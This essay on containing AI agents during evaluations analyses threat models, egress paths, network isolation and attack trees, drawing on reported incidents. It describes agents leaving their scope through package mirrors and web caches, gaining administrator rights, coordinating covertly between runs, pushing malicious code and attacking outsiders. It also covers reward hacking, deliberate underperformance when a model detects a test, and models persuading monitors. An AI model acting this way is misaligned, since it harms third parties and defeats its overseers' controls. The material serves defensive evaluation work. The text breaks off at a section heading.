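The scanners did much worse on current code. Each produced about 3,500 to 3,800 warnings on the full OpenClaw repository. The researchers checked 25 from each scanner, and 3 of each 25 were correct, a precision of 12%. All six correct warnings came from narrow rules, although broad rules produced most of the warnings. Fifty warnings are too few to settle the rate, but at 12%, someone running these scanners on a harness would read about eight warnings for each real problem.

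The most common type of flaw in the advisories was authorisation bypass, with 77 of the 446. This is the most useful number in the audit for an evaluator, because an evaluation environment relies heavily on the agent having some permissions and lacking others. Zhang and colleagues had good reasons for dropping repudiation and denial of service from a code audit, but those exclusions are unsuitable for an evaluation environment. An evaluator who used their five classes as a complete checklist would not be prompted to ask about altered transcripts or an outage like the one on 4 July.

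### Threat classes made for sandboxes

STRIDE's designers were thinking about Microsoft's products. *AI Sandboxes*, the paper whose eight-part definition served earlier as a check on the diagram, has a list of threats made for test environments. It describes each threat with six fields:

*τ* = (*α*, *π*, *B*<sub>viol</sub>, *X*<sub>target</sub>, *Y*<sub>impact</sub>, *V*<sub>ctrl</sub>)

These are the actor, the path, the boundary it violates, the part of the sandbox it targets, the consequence, and a record of the control. The list has ten classes:

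| Class | Actor or source |
|---|---|
| T1 | The system under test, misaligned or malicious |
| T2 | An outsider attacking the infrastructure |
| T3 | Another user of the same shared machines |
| T4 | A human insider who alters or selectively reports evidence |
| T5 | A compromised plugin, dataset or software package |
| T6 | An attacker on the link between a simulation and physical equipment |
| T7 | An attacker who deceives sensors |
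| T8 | Someone who games a benchmark |
| T9 | Someone who exposes private data, deliberately or carelessly |
| T10 | A decision-maker who reads too much into the result |

T6 and T7 do not apply to a capture-the-flag test, but most of the others do. T10 is a useful addition because an evaluation can still go wrong after every computer involved has worked correctly.

The paper also divides the consequences into two kinds. In a containment breach, harm gets out of the sandbox. In evidentiary corruption, the sandbox holds, but the record of the experiment is false and someone draws a confident conclusion from it. STRIDE does not make this distinction, which is the most important one for an evaluator because the two need different repairs, as the small effect of network blocks on cheating suggested.

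A simple rule connects corrupted evidence to the conclusions people draw. Suppose a claim *D* depends on several kinds of evidence, and *e*(*d*) is the grade that each one deserves, from absent through weak and moderate to strong. The support for the claim is then the lowest of those grades:

*L*(*D*) = min *e*(*d*)

Suppose a laboratory wants to claim that its model solved 40% of the tasks unaided, and it has strong transcripts but only weak evidence that agents couldn't influence the scorer. The claim is weakly supported, because its support is only as strong as its weakest evidence. An agent that made the transcripts look even better wouldn't change that, but one that made the scorer look isolated would create false assurance. One of the paper's examples concerns agents that do well with sandboxed tools. If nobody has tested whether permission checks would restrain such an agent on real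 accounts, there is no support for calling it safe on those accounts, however high its score.

The list's drawback is that a single class, T1, covers nearly everything this subject is about, including inflating a score, hiding unsafe behaviour, misusing tools and escaping constraints. An evaluator who already assumes that the model is the adversary gets one row from *AI Sandboxes* and 94 questions from STRIDE. The two work better together, with *AI Sandboxes* supplying the actor and the consequence, and STRIDE supplying the ways the actor could cause it. The ten classes come from a review of literature and standards and haven't had STRIDE's decades of use.

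The paper counts a control only if a record shows that it was active during the run and responded as intended, a rule worth adopting whichever list an evaluator uses. AISI's proxy with dummy keys would have looked fine in a table of planned controls, and the problem with it emerged only when an agent tried to get past it.

### What the six categories handle badly

*Securing Agentic AI* (2025) rejects STRIDE for agents, along with PASTA, another threat modeling method, on the ground that both treat a system's architecture as static and can't deal with misaligned goals or emergent behaviour. It uses MAESTRO instead, a framework that divides an agent into seven layers. In *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) argues that STRIDE and ordinary data-flow diagrams still apply to the whole system but may miss threats peculiar to language models. He offers eight extra prompts for these threats, including prompt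 injection, hallucination and over-reliance on the model.

Those prompts are for people who build a language model into a product and worry about what it will get wrong. Over-reliance comes closest to the evaluator's problem, since it covers models that run with more access than anyone is supervising. None of the eight concerns a model that works against the people running it. (Shostack might well object to that description, because anthropomorphization is another of the eight.)

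The complaint about static architecture is partly justified. Microsoft says a given design has a fixed set of threats, but the agents at OpenAI changed the design during their runs. They created repositories and administrator accounts, and on 19 July they set up load balancers (which distribute incoming traffic) that may have exposed part of the research infrastructure to the internet. A diagram reviewed in June would have been out of date in July. STRIDE can still cover this, because changing the configuration is tampering. That label suggests the remedy OpenAI chose, which is controls that prevent workloads from altering their own network boundaries or creating new routes out.

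Someone defending STRIDE can also recast most of the remaining problems as failures of integrity or authorisation, though this works better for some problems than for others.

A team looking for elevation of privilege can miss an agent that uses authorised access outside its scope. At AISI such a team would have found none, because no agent broke through anything to reach the internet. AISI had authorised too much, because the agents needed to download tools and were given the whole internet. Its new network controls are the natural repair, but an agent that fetches a tool from GitHub and an agent that deceives a maintainer there are using the same site. A rule that permits downloads and forbids posting would separate those two cases, while others would still depend on what the agent was trying to do. Zhang and colleagues ran into this limit in source code. Their rules found only 37.5% to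 50% of the flaws in which a list of forbidden items was missing an entry, because nothing in the code shows what the list ought to contain.

STRIDE-per-element doesn't fully cover harm to outsiders, because it checks an outside party only for spoofing and repudiation. Microsoft reasons that tampering, disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege don't make much sense for something that could be a human being. That is reasonable when the outside party is a customer and the goal is to protect your own product, but here a team could answer all 94 questions about the invented evaluation without asking whether an agent might copy another company's code repositories. The recasting works if the team applies all six categories to "everyone else", as it would to a process, which adds four questions. Most of the answers will concern the environment's outgoing connections, since the evaluator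 doesn't control outsiders' security.

STRIDE-per-element misses cooperation between runs for a different reason. OpenAI's agents set up their first message board without breaking into anything, and each write to the mirror was an authorised action on a working service. The method examines one element at a time, and Hernan and colleagues concede that parts which are individually safe may not be safe in combination. They also recommend simplifying diagrams by merging similar elements inside a boundary, which makes the problem worse because 500 sandboxes would become a single box and any communication between them would disappear from the diagram. The same article does list an old design principle, "Beware of shared resources," that covers this case.

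Once the evaluator treats every run as a separate party with no right to another run's data, a message between runs is information disclosure, and the matching controls are separate logins and a read-only mirror. OpenAI now intends to escalate when runs coordinate without authorisation. A rule would be harder to write for a system that permits some cooperation, and OpenAI's models do have an official tool for working together. OpenAI believes the improvised channels grew out of training with that tool.

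The recasting has been tested most thoroughly on cheating. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) treats cheating as an integrity problem in machine-learning tasks, where an agent can raise its score by changing how the evaluation computes the metric or by reading the test data. Unscripted agents tried to tamper with the evaluator in about half of their episodes. Locking the evaluator eliminated these attempts but added a median 25% to 31% to the running time. Each defence blocked only one of the two routes, so blocking both required a combination. The experiment covered three tasks and two models, so the rate may not generalise, but classifying the problem as tampering led directly to a control that worked.

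BenchShield, by Zheng and colleagues, takes the idea furthest and also shows its limits. It puts two failures in the same class only if they break the same boundary condition and need the same evidence and the same repair. STRIDE's "integrity" is a much looser category. In one BenchShield case, the scorer was properly isolated and the agent submitted a mathematical proof through the permitted channel, but the submission disabled a check the scorer relied on, and the run got full marks. Calling this an integrity failure is correct and might have prompted someone to examine what a submission can contain. In the earlier case of the agent that copied public answers, nobody had altered anything and the data was open to all. To call that a confidentiality failure, the evaluator must first declare that a public file is secret from the agent.

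Such lines are hard to draw. OpenAI says that most of the cheating it sees involves answers found on public websites or in the version history of code, and that finding a shortcut is often what people want from a capable agent. STRIDE is good for finding ways to break rules but not much help in coming up with them, so recasting scope, cooperation and cheating in STRIDE's terms works only to the extent that the evaluator has already written down what the agent may do, which runs may share data and where an answer may come from.

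The reply fails almost completely for deliberate underperformance. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) separates exploitation of a test's mechanics, which it measures, from evaluation awareness, in which a model behaves differently because it knows it is being tested. An agent that holds back because it has recognised a test doesn't need to exploit anything, read forbidden data, change files or send unusual traffic, and the scorer correctly records a failure. The run would pass all six of BenchShield's structural checks. An evaluator could say that the measurement has lost integrity, but no element or flow in the diagram would show the damage, and the label doesn't lead to a control. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) lists strategic and deceptive misalignment as a separate category among threats to an agent's goals. An evaluator who used only STRIDE would probably have omitted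 it.

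## Finding and closing egress paths

A model can deliberately underperform without this showing on the diagram, but harm to an outsider does show, because the agent needs an egress path, which is any route by which data or actions can leave the environment. Evaluators can look for these paths in advance, but first they have to decide whether the test needs one.

### Whether to allow internet access

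Irregular still argues that some evaluations need controlled internet access, although the open connection in its own environment was a mistake. Real attackers use the internet, so a scenario without it is less realistic and gives weaker evidence of what people could do with the model after release. AISI had similar reasons for opening its cyber ranges. Both organisations want to know the most a model can do, and a model that fails offline because it lacks a common tool may look safer than it is.

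Cutting off internet access can also accidentally make a task impossible, as happened at OpenAI in May with tasks that depended on online files.

However, internet access puts most of the risk on people who never agreed to take part in the evaluation. It also makes the score harder to interpret, since an agent with a browser may find a published answer instead of solving the problem. And the evaluator loses a simple way to detect problems, because an outside connection no longer proves that something is wrong.

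Most arguments for giving an agent internet access only justify giving it particular things from the internet. An agent that needs a software library doesn't need to be able to open a GitHub account. The evaluator can install tools beforehand or supply saved copies of useful pages. The live internet is much harder to copy for tests that depend on real companies and people responding, but those tests are also the most likely to hurt someone.

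AISI already had fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except its cyber ranges, so the agents it was testing for hacking ability had the freest access to the internet. It now requires active justification for internet access. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident, and *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it was ready to resume most evaluation activity in the week of 1 October, about two months later. A pause of that length is a substantial setback for an institute whose job is to test new models before the public gets them.

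A requirement to justify access could mean little if any plausible paragraph satisfies it. When outside evaluators want internet access for a pre-release model, Anthropic uses a more specific test. It works with them to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its declared scope. AISI's July runs would have failed this test because nothing was checking whether they stayed within scope.

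OpenAI has gone further for its own high-risk workloads, using technical controls to block them from reaching the internet directly or through another service. The only exception is a cached service that some workflows need. Other research workloads can use that service to fetch live pages, but only case by case. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it assesses requests for internet access in tests that outsiders run on its models.

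OpenAI's rule is safer, but Anthropic's is more useful to an evaluator who must sometimes grant permission, because it makes permission depend on an ability the evaluator can demonstrate beforehand.

### Three kinds of egress path

| Kind of path | Main published case | What the evaluator assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct connection left open | Irregular's capture-the-flag environment | There was no connection |
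| Access granted on purpose | AISI's cyber ranges | Agents would use it to get tools |
| Indirect path through a permitted service | OpenAI's package mirror and web cache | The service would do only its own job |

An open direct connection is the easiest egress path to close once someone notices it. Early reports of the mistake at Irregular listed Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as the affected developers, and *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) adds Google. Irregular told all four in late July, and Google was the last to disclose.

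Such mistakes aren't limited to one contractor. Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations and found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, although none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

Access granted on purpose is harder to limit because the connection is working as intended. An outgoing connection may also let traffic in. OpenAI reports that in one run at AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol used a public service to make a server inside its own test environment reachable from the internet. The setup failed and there is no evidence that anyone connected to it, but a diagram showing only outgoing traffic would have missed this risk.

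Indirect paths are the hardest to find. The package mirror is the best-known case, but OpenAI's web cache was another. OpenAI reports that on 26 May, agents used the cache to set up a small relay program on Hugging Face, then sent a Google search through it. A list of permitted sites offers little protection if one of them will run a program that contacts sites not on the list.

The model's developer may also provide an indirect path out of the sandbox. Some developers offer web search or code execution that runs on their servers, where the sandbox's network rules have no effect. METR's *Isolation Levels*, part of the documentation for its evaluation software Hawk, advises evaluators to treat enabling such a tool as granting network access. Hawk can reject requests for these tools, and its error message leaves out the setting that would allow them because "the caller can be the model under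 evaluation".

### What "no internet access" leaves out

In July, OpenAI's evaluation workloads had no direct internet access. OpenAI now says this restriction was insufficient when workloads could reach shared services, cloud infrastructure or private network links that led elsewhere. "No internet access" usually means only that one connection is missing, so the evaluator needs to know whether any chain of connections leads to the internet.

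The invented evaluation from earlier has 13 elements, and the sandbox has arrows to four of them: the target machine, the mirror, the model API proxy and the scorer. Arrows from those four lead, directly or indirectly, to five more, leaving out only the task definitions, the answer key and "everyone else". Everyone else may be reachable too, because the arrows lead to the public registries, and everyone else downloads software from them. Claude Mythos 5 harmed strangers through a public registry in this way.

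Most of these chains are harmless as long as each service does only its own job. The evaluator can therefore list what each service between the sandbox and the outside must refuse to do. For example, the mirror must never fetch an address the agent chooses. Someone can test that rule, whereas someone given only the rule "no internet access" is likely to test just the direct connection.

Even a good test can mislead if it is too short. OpenAI brought its rebuilt mirror online early on 6 July. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed that day, which would have looked like proof that the repair had worked, but agents got out less than 36 hours later.

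### Closing the network by default

A default-deny rule for outbound traffic blocks every destination that nobody has approved. Anthropic applies this rule to its own computing clusters as well as to outside evaluators. OpenAI is restricting its research clusters to a tightly controlled list of destinations.

METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* explains in detail how such a rule works. By default, a Hawk sandbox can reach only a DNS service and the other containers in the same run. At Hawk's stricter setting, the evaluator must list the exact name of any website the agent needs to reach.

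METR has also built a version of the rule that would have helped AISI, one that permits downloads and forbids posting. Hawk's proxy, where it is in use, normally accepts only requests to read from a listed site. An agent can copy a GitHub repository but can't upload changes to it, so AISI's agent could not have proposed its malicious code through a proxy like this. The rule makes misuse much harder, but it doesn't make a permitted site safe. METR points out that a request to read a page can itself carry data out, and that its proxy doesn't control what a site does when it receives one.

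The drawback is mostly inconvenience. A download from Hugging Face, for example, needs two further hosts that few people would think to list. If an evaluator's list leaves out a host that the task's author had included, Hawk drops it without an error and the agent's connections to it fail. This can make a solvable task impossible, and agents have misbehaved most on impossible tasks. METR recommends launching one small run before scaling up, which is an easy way to catch such omissions.

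An evaluator who doesn't want to list individual hosts can allow access to the whole internet with a single character. In most configurations this bypasses the proxy, which removes both the record of requests and the ban on posting. Listing the allowed sites is better, even if the list is long.

### API keys and shared services

If the API keys stay outside the environment, as Anthropic recommends, an agent can't leak or reuse them. In Hawk, the harness calls the model from outside the sandbox. METR gives the sandbox neither a key nor the address of the service that handles model requests, and Hawk rejects any configuration that includes a key.

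Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation software, also keeps the harness outside the sandbox. According to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, Inspect sends commands into the sandbox, and nothing happens there unless Inspect has started it. Moving the invented evaluation's harness outside in the same way would remove the arrow from the sandbox to the model API proxy.

Moving the harness out creates a smaller problem, because a trusted program now has to read whatever the agent's commands return. AISI says agents might in future use that channel to attack Inspect's code, and it is considering defences. The change also makes the test somewhat less realistic when the evaluator is testing a finished product that normally runs its harness on the user's machine.

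Keeping the keys outside the environment doesn't make the remaining connection safe, since OpenClaw got its list of AISI's models through such a connection. A proxy should therefore answer only the requests that the evaluation needs.

Shared services need the same treatment. OpenAI says it is isolating, restricting or replacing every service that its high-risk workloads can still reach, and Anthropic has retired some of its shared internal services. The easiest change is to make the service read-only and give each run its own login, but neither would stop an agent that finds a flaw in the service. Giving each run a private copy keeps runs from interacting through the service, but only removing it closes the path completely.

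Removing the package mirror has the biggest drawbacks, however, because the mirror was itself a safety measure. Without it, an evaluator has to predict which packages the agent will need, build them into each sandbox beforehand, and rebuild the sandbox when the prediction is wrong. If this becomes too annoying, someone will ask for a direct connection again.

The cached internet service that OpenAI uses as a replacement in some workflows is also shared. Stored pages are safer than live ones, but agents misused the earlier web cache in May, so the new one warrants as much suspicion as the mirror did.

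### Virtual machines and a second network control

Containers on the same machine normally share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so code that takes over the kernel controls everything running there. A virtual machine has its own kernel. OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted model code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. Anthropic has moved its high-risk internal cyber sandboxes to what it calls more robust isolation, and AISI offers a virtual-machine plugin for high-risk evaluations.

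A virtual machine protects the host and does nothing about the network, as AISI's incident showed.

METR is unusually open about the drawbacks of stronger isolation. None of Hawk's hardened options supports GPUs, which machine-learning tasks often need. An evaluator can exempt part of the sandbox, but that part then runs as an ordinary container. Some of the virtual machines can't run older 32-bit programs, and browsers fail on them unless someone turns off the browser's built-in protection.

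Restricting network access can also slow the sandbox. The most restrictive network setting on one type of virtual machine records every program before letting it start. With this recording, a loop running on half a processor started about 35 programs a second, one after another, compared with about 410 without it. With 64 such loops running at once, there was no difference. Many evaluators could accept the slowdown, but it may lower a model's score if the task has a time limit.

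OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, describes offline environments for training and evaluation. The company's red-teaming agents nevertheless found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by novel paths and communicate between isolated tasks.

Evaluators therefore need a second network control outside the sandbox, where an agent that has taken over the sandbox can't switch it off. OpenAI now has one set of controls at the sandbox and an independent set in the surrounding cluster. METR similarly has the host machine enforce network rules for one type of virtual machine. On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound controls held even against an agent that had taken over the machine hosting its sandbox, which is good evidence that outside controls help.

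The same agent's escape through the mirror shows the limit of adding layers. Suppose each of two independent controls fails with probability *p*, and a service that both of them permit offers a way around with probability *s*. The chance of a way out is then

1 − (1 − *p*²)(1 − *s*)

If *p* is 1% and *s* is 5%, the result is about 5.01%. A third control would remove most of the extra 0.01 percentage points and leave the 5% unchanged. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an evaluator with a mirror like OpenAI's should deal with the mirror before buying another firewall.

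The second control takes staff time. Both sets of rules have to allow a legitimate connection before it works, and when a connection fails, someone has to find out which set blocked it. Using a single configuration for both controls would be easier, but one mistake in it could open both.

### Keeping the boundary in place

OpenAI bars workloads from altering their own boundary, because an agent that can edit the network rules can give itself access without breaking them. OpenAI enforces its network restrictions in gateways and separate firewalls, and the ban also applies to services that an agent has compromised.

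Task authors can also weaken a boundary, usually with good intentions. At Hawk's stricter level, the person who launches an evaluation decides what it may reach, and Hawk rejects a task that asks for internet access when the evaluation allows none. Some protections apply regardless of what a task's author writes. On Hawk's default platform, for example, METR always blocks sandboxes from reaching its main internal network and the cloud services that hand out credentials. Anthropic is building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

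This rule makes researchers less independent, since someone who used to open a connection in a minute now has to ask another person, perhaps with a deadline close. It is still worthwhile for high-risk tests, because the person who most wants the connection is badly placed to judge its risk.

Evaluators also have to verify the configuration before every evaluation, as Anthropic asks, because environments change. OpenAI notes that gaps often come from human error, or from several changes over days or weeks that seemed unrelated. The outside world changes too. Irregular normally checks that an invented company name doesn't belong to anyone, but its initial check missed the little-known real domain that models later attacked. It now wants to repeat such checks continuously, because people keep registering new domains.

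Settings can also interact in ways their author didn't expect. At Hawk's standard level, opening the internet for one container in a sandbox opens it for every other container the author hasn't explicitly cut off. METR says Hawk doesn't yet check a configuration automatically before a cyber evaluation, and tells users to generate the final settings and confirm that the permitted destinations are the ones they intended. This catches a mistake in the file but not a service that behaves differently from its settings, so the evaluator also has to test connections from inside the sandbox.

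Time is the main constraint on verification. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run at least several thousand simulations on a new model. A developer that wants every egress path checked will have to allow more time, or pay to have the environment ready before the model is.

All these controls also have to cover the environments where models are evaluated. From April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. This company-wide effort also blocked outbound traffic and retired shared services, but Anthropic says the effort missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

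### Matching isolation to the evaluation

Few evaluations need every control at full strength. The sandboxing protocol that accompanies AISI's toolkit helps evaluators choose controls by separating isolation into three axes. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model can use and whether it can run code. Host isolation stops the model from escaping to the underlying machine or compromising it. Network isolation controls the model's contact with outside systems.

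An evaluator might apply the three axes like this:

| Evaluation | Tooling | Host | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written exam questions | No tools | No sandbox needed | None |
| Spreadsheet task | Shell and Python | Container, or a virtual machine for a leading model | None, with every file supplied |
| Research on current events | Browser only | Container | Named sites, reading only |
| Capture-the-flag task | Shell and attack tools | Virtual machine | The target only, with tools installed beforehand |

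The toolkit has three plugins of increasing complexity. The first runs a few containers and is for getting started, the second builds larger environments and starts or stops containers as needed, and the third provides virtual machines. AISI uses all three and has helped METR, Apollo Research and the US government's AI testing centre adopt them.

The protocol's separate axes are its best feature because they expose a combination that a single rating would hide. In July, AISI had strong host isolation and almost no network isolation, which someone using a single ten-point scale could have rated a five.

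AISI already had this protocol when its agents went out of scope, so having a good classification wasn't enough. Under the toolkit, a senior owner and a technical lead make the choice case by case. That lets them fit the controls closely to the test, but people have to notice when an old decision no longer suits a new model. AISI now says that good containment shouldn't depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries.

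METR's scheme is blunter and fits individual tests less well. It has two levels, strict and standard. Under strict, Hawk refuses to start an evaluation unless it can apply all of the controls, and a single task within the evaluation can be stricter than the rest but never looser. An organisation can make strict the default, so that the environment stays closed if someone forgets to choose a level. For an organisation that runs many tests by many authors, that default is probably the safer starting point, using AISI's axes to argue for exceptions.

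### Government and industry guidance

In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate what it calls "super intelligence" agents. The practices begin with technical controls, including verifying and strengthening containment before resuming agent activity. OpenAI's incomplete repair of its mirror in July supports that advice.

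NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's "explicit or implicit" policies, controls or security measures. AISI never told its agents not to deceive people over the open connection, but the episode still counts as an incident because the definition covers implicit policies. An evaluator who follows this definition can't assume that an agent may do everything a permitted connection makes possible.

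The agencies' practices are general, and more specific standards for internet access are still in preparation. Irregular has promised a white paper on best practices covering internet access, and OpenAI plans to contribute. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes to work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards, but AISI isn't seeking to make them compulsory. Until such standards exist, a developer that hires an outside evaluator has to put its network requirements in the contract and check compliance itself.

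## Using attack trees to decide which controls matter most

Most evaluators lack the staff to introduce every network control at once, so they have to decide which to introduce first. An attack tree can help by showing which controls block several routes to the same harm and which block only one.

### Schneier's safe

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains the method with a physical safe. The attacker's goal, opening the safe, goes at the top of the tree. Below it are four ways to achieve it: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so it's easy to open later.

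The goal is an OR node because achieving any one of the alternatives is enough. Each alternative becomes a smaller goal with its own branches. For example, an attacker can learn the combination by finding it written down or by getting it from the owner, perhaps with a bribe. An AND node requires all of its branches to succeed. For example, to overhear the combination, the attacker has to listen in on a conversation and get the owner to say it during that conversation.

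The analyst gives a value to each leaf (a step the tree doesn't split further) and works upwards. The simplest values are "possible" and "impossible". An OR node is possible if any of its branches is, and an AND node only if all of them are. With Schneier's illustrative values, the only possible attacks are cutting the safe open and bribing the owner.

An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches. If the contents of the safe are worth $100,000, the owner can ignore every attack that costs more.

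Costs also help the owner judge a countermeasure. In Schneier's tree, the cheapest attack on the safe that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the necessary bribe to $80,000, the cost of the cheapest such attack rises only to $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to threaten the same person. A further pay rise would not make the safe more expensive to open until the owner deals with the thugs.

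Schneier advises analysts to combine the tree with what they know about the attacker. Bored graduate students, for example, probably won't try blackmail. Money is mostly the wrong measure for an evaluated model, because the evaluator pays for the attempts. A model also moves to another branch when it can't use the first. Anthropic describes how Claude Mythos 5 failed to pay for a phone number it needed for an email account, then found a free email provider. Marking branches as possible or impossible, or giving them probabilities, therefore suits this adversary better than pricing them.

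### A tree for runs that leave their scope

In *Attack Trees*, a chapter of his textbook on threat modeling, Shostack (2014) recommends putting either an attacker's goal or a high-impact action at the top of the tree. A high-impact action suits an evaluation better because evaluators don't have to decide what the model wanted. Shostack also warns that trees written as outlines often leave it unclear whether the items are alternatives or joint conditions, so the tree below includes labels for each. Its branches are the three kinds of egress path that evaluators have reported, and each condition is a missing control.

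A run acts on a system outside its scope if ANY of A, B or C happens:

- A. Someone leaves a direct connection open by mistake, as at Irregular, and ALL of these are true:
  - nobody tested the connections before the run
  - the prompt didn't forbid acting on outside systems
  - nothing stopped the run when it left its scope
- B. The evaluator grants internet access on purpose, as AISI did, and ALL of these are true:
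  - no network rule limited what agents could do with the access
  - the prompt didn't forbid acting on outside systems
  - nothing stopped the run when it left its scope
- C. A permitted service offers an indirect path, as OpenAI's package mirror did, and BOTH of these are true:
  - no outside control confined the service to its own job
  - nothing stopped the run when it left its scope

Removing any one condition from an AND node breaks that branch. Testing the connections breaks A, limiting the granted access breaks B, and confining the service breaks C. A clear scope in the prompt breaks both A and B. The lack of a clear scope isn't a condition under C because OpenAI's agents had a clear scope and many of them knowingly ignored it. Only the last condition appears under all three branches, so only a control that stops a run when it leaves its scope defeats the whole tree by itself.

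*ATM* (2023), which sets out a formal logic for questions about attack trees, defines an attack as minimal if removing any one step would make it fail. This tree has three minimal attacks, one per branch, and an evaluator has to block at least one step in each. If the evaluator can't stop runs, this takes at least two controls: a clear scope and a confined service. An evaluator who doesn't want to rely on the model following instructions needs three controls, one for each branch.

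That reluctance is reasonable. In July, Anthropic thought that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. That looks optimistic given its later replays, in which a reminder worked less well with each passing turn. AISI says it hadn't previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. A scope statement takes almost no effort to add and should be in every prompt, but the branches it's supposed to block shouldn't be rated "impossible".

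The stop control is also harder to provide than it looks as one line in a tree, because something has to notice that the run has left its scope, judge the case correctly and end the run in time. OpenAI's on-call staff misjudged the 27 June alert, and AISI's alert came up to three days late.

To prevent the first harmful action, a control has to act before the command runs. Anthropic has built a classifier that blocks a flagged action before the tool runs it, then ends the task and alerts a person. In an assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic (2026) reports that its new live blocking monitors reliably catch such behaviour. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about these incidents when it ran the test.

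A stronger sandbox isn't on any of the branches. Even the OpenAI agent that tried to leave from a captured host machine had to go through the mirror. Schneier makes a similar point about PGP, a program for encrypting email. People worried about the length of its encryption keys, although an attacker could much more easily record what the victim typed. He compares longer keys to planting one enormous stake in the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it, when a lower fence all the way round would do more good.

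Virtual machines are still useful because they protect the evaluator's own systems. That is a different goal, and Schneier gives each goal a separate tree. The controls would rank differently again in a tree for "the score is wrong", because most cheating on benchmarks happens inside the sandbox.

### Many runs

The analysis so far has treated each control as either present or absent. Real controls work most of the time but sometimes fail, and evaluators repeat their runs thousands of times. The earlier formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, gives the chance of at least one event in *n* independent runs, where *p* is the chance of the event in a single run.

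Anthropic's first search found 6 such runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, an evaluator who launches 10,000 runs has a 35% chance of at least one event. AISI's rate was 10 in 122, or 8.2%. At that rate, the chance of at least one event passes 50% at the ninth run and reaches about 95% after 35 and 99.98% after 100.

Neither figure is a forecast. Anthropic's own numbers give very different answers depending on what someone counts:

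| Count | Chance of at least one event in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|
| 6 runs in 141,006 | 35% |
| 3 incidents in 141,006 runs | 19% |
| 7 runs in 481 million transcripts | 0.015% |

The second row counts the four runs that attacked the same company as one event, which is sensible because they made the same mistake about the same badly chosen name. Such clustering makes the formula overstate the chance of at least one event. In the invented evaluation, with 50 tasks and ten attempts at each, suppose that 1% of runs would leave their scope. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one event in 500 runs is 99%. If the cause always lies in the task, so that all ten attempts go wrong or none does, the chance is about 39%. A test with no events is then more likely, but each event would consist of ten bad runs instead of one.

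Runs can also influence each other, as AISI's did through GitHub, so the tenth bad run there wasn't a fresh roll of the dice.

The third row uses Anthropic's wider search, which includes the incident that its first search missed. The wider search also covered many transcripts from evaluations unrelated to security, in which an attack on a stranger was never likely. Including these transcripts lowers the estimated rate much more than the extra incident raises it.

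The conditions of a run matter more than the average across runs, because an average over very different conditions describes none of them accurately. A run in a properly sealed environment may have almost no chance of reaching an outsider, but Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in most runs of Anthropic's simulated exercise with no solution inside its scope.

AISI's figure has the same problem on a smaller scale, since nearly all of its bad runs came from one model. The five models with no recorded events had 44 runs between them, too few to rule out a true rate of several percent. If their true rate were 6.6% and the runs were independent, there would still be a one in 20 chance of seeing no events in 44 runs, whereas 100 runs would almost certainly include at least one.

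The formula is more useful for setting a target. To keep the chance of even one event in 10,000 runs below 1%, an evaluator needs a rate of about one in a million per run. That is about 40 times lower than the rate from Anthropic's first search, and it's hard to imagine one control achieving it.

### Two layers

Anthropic concluded in August that its evaluations had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. The usual remedy is to add a second layer, which appears in an attack tree as an AND node because an agent has to get past both layers.

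Suppose that each of two controls fails 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail together with probability

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or once in 10,000. If one fault opens both, they can fail together up to 1% of the time, which is 100 times as often. Even a little overlap does a lot of damage. If one in ten of each control's failures comes from a shared cause, the two fail together about 0.11% of the time, or 11 times as often as independent controls would.

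The difference between independent controls and controls that share a fault grows over many runs. Suppose an agent looks for a way out in one run in 100, and two independent controls each fail in 1% of those runs. An escape then happens once in a million runs, which meets the target. If the same fault always opens both controls, the rate is one in 10,000, even though the environment has the same controls. Over 10,000 runs, the chance of at least one escape is 1% with independent controls and 63% with the shared fault.

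Several of the failures in the 2026 incidents shared causes. OpenAI's shared login for the mirror weakened two protections, because it let separate runs leave messages for each other and gave the agents their starting point for gaining administrator rights. At Irregular, both organisations believed that the environment was sealed, which probably explains why nobody tested the connections or watched for outside traffic. Two conditions on branch A may therefore have had a single cause.

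The model's reasoning can also be a shared cause of failure. For example, some of Anthropic's monitors accepted Mythos 5's argument that its targets were simulated. So an instruction to leave real systems alone and a monitor that relies on the agent's reasoning could fail together. A network rule is better to pair with either one because it doesn't depend on what the agent believes.

OpenAI argues that a group of agents facing several independent controls has to get around all of them at once. This is true only if someone repairs each control after it fails. If a control stays broken, as the mirror did while it held earlier agents' keys, later agents can take their time working on the next one.

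Sharing also complicates the calculation for a whole tree. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) distinguishes proper trees from graphs whose branches share parts. The tree above is such a graph because the stop control sits under all three branches. Suppose the stop control fails 10% of the time and the other conditions in each branch are met 10% of the time. Treating the branches as independent gives a 2.97% probability of reaching the goal, while the correct answer is 2.71%. Ignoring overlap between alternatives thus makes the estimate slightly too high, but ignoring overlap between layers can make it far too low, so an evaluator with little time should look for shared causes among the layers.

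### Unknown flaws and old estimates

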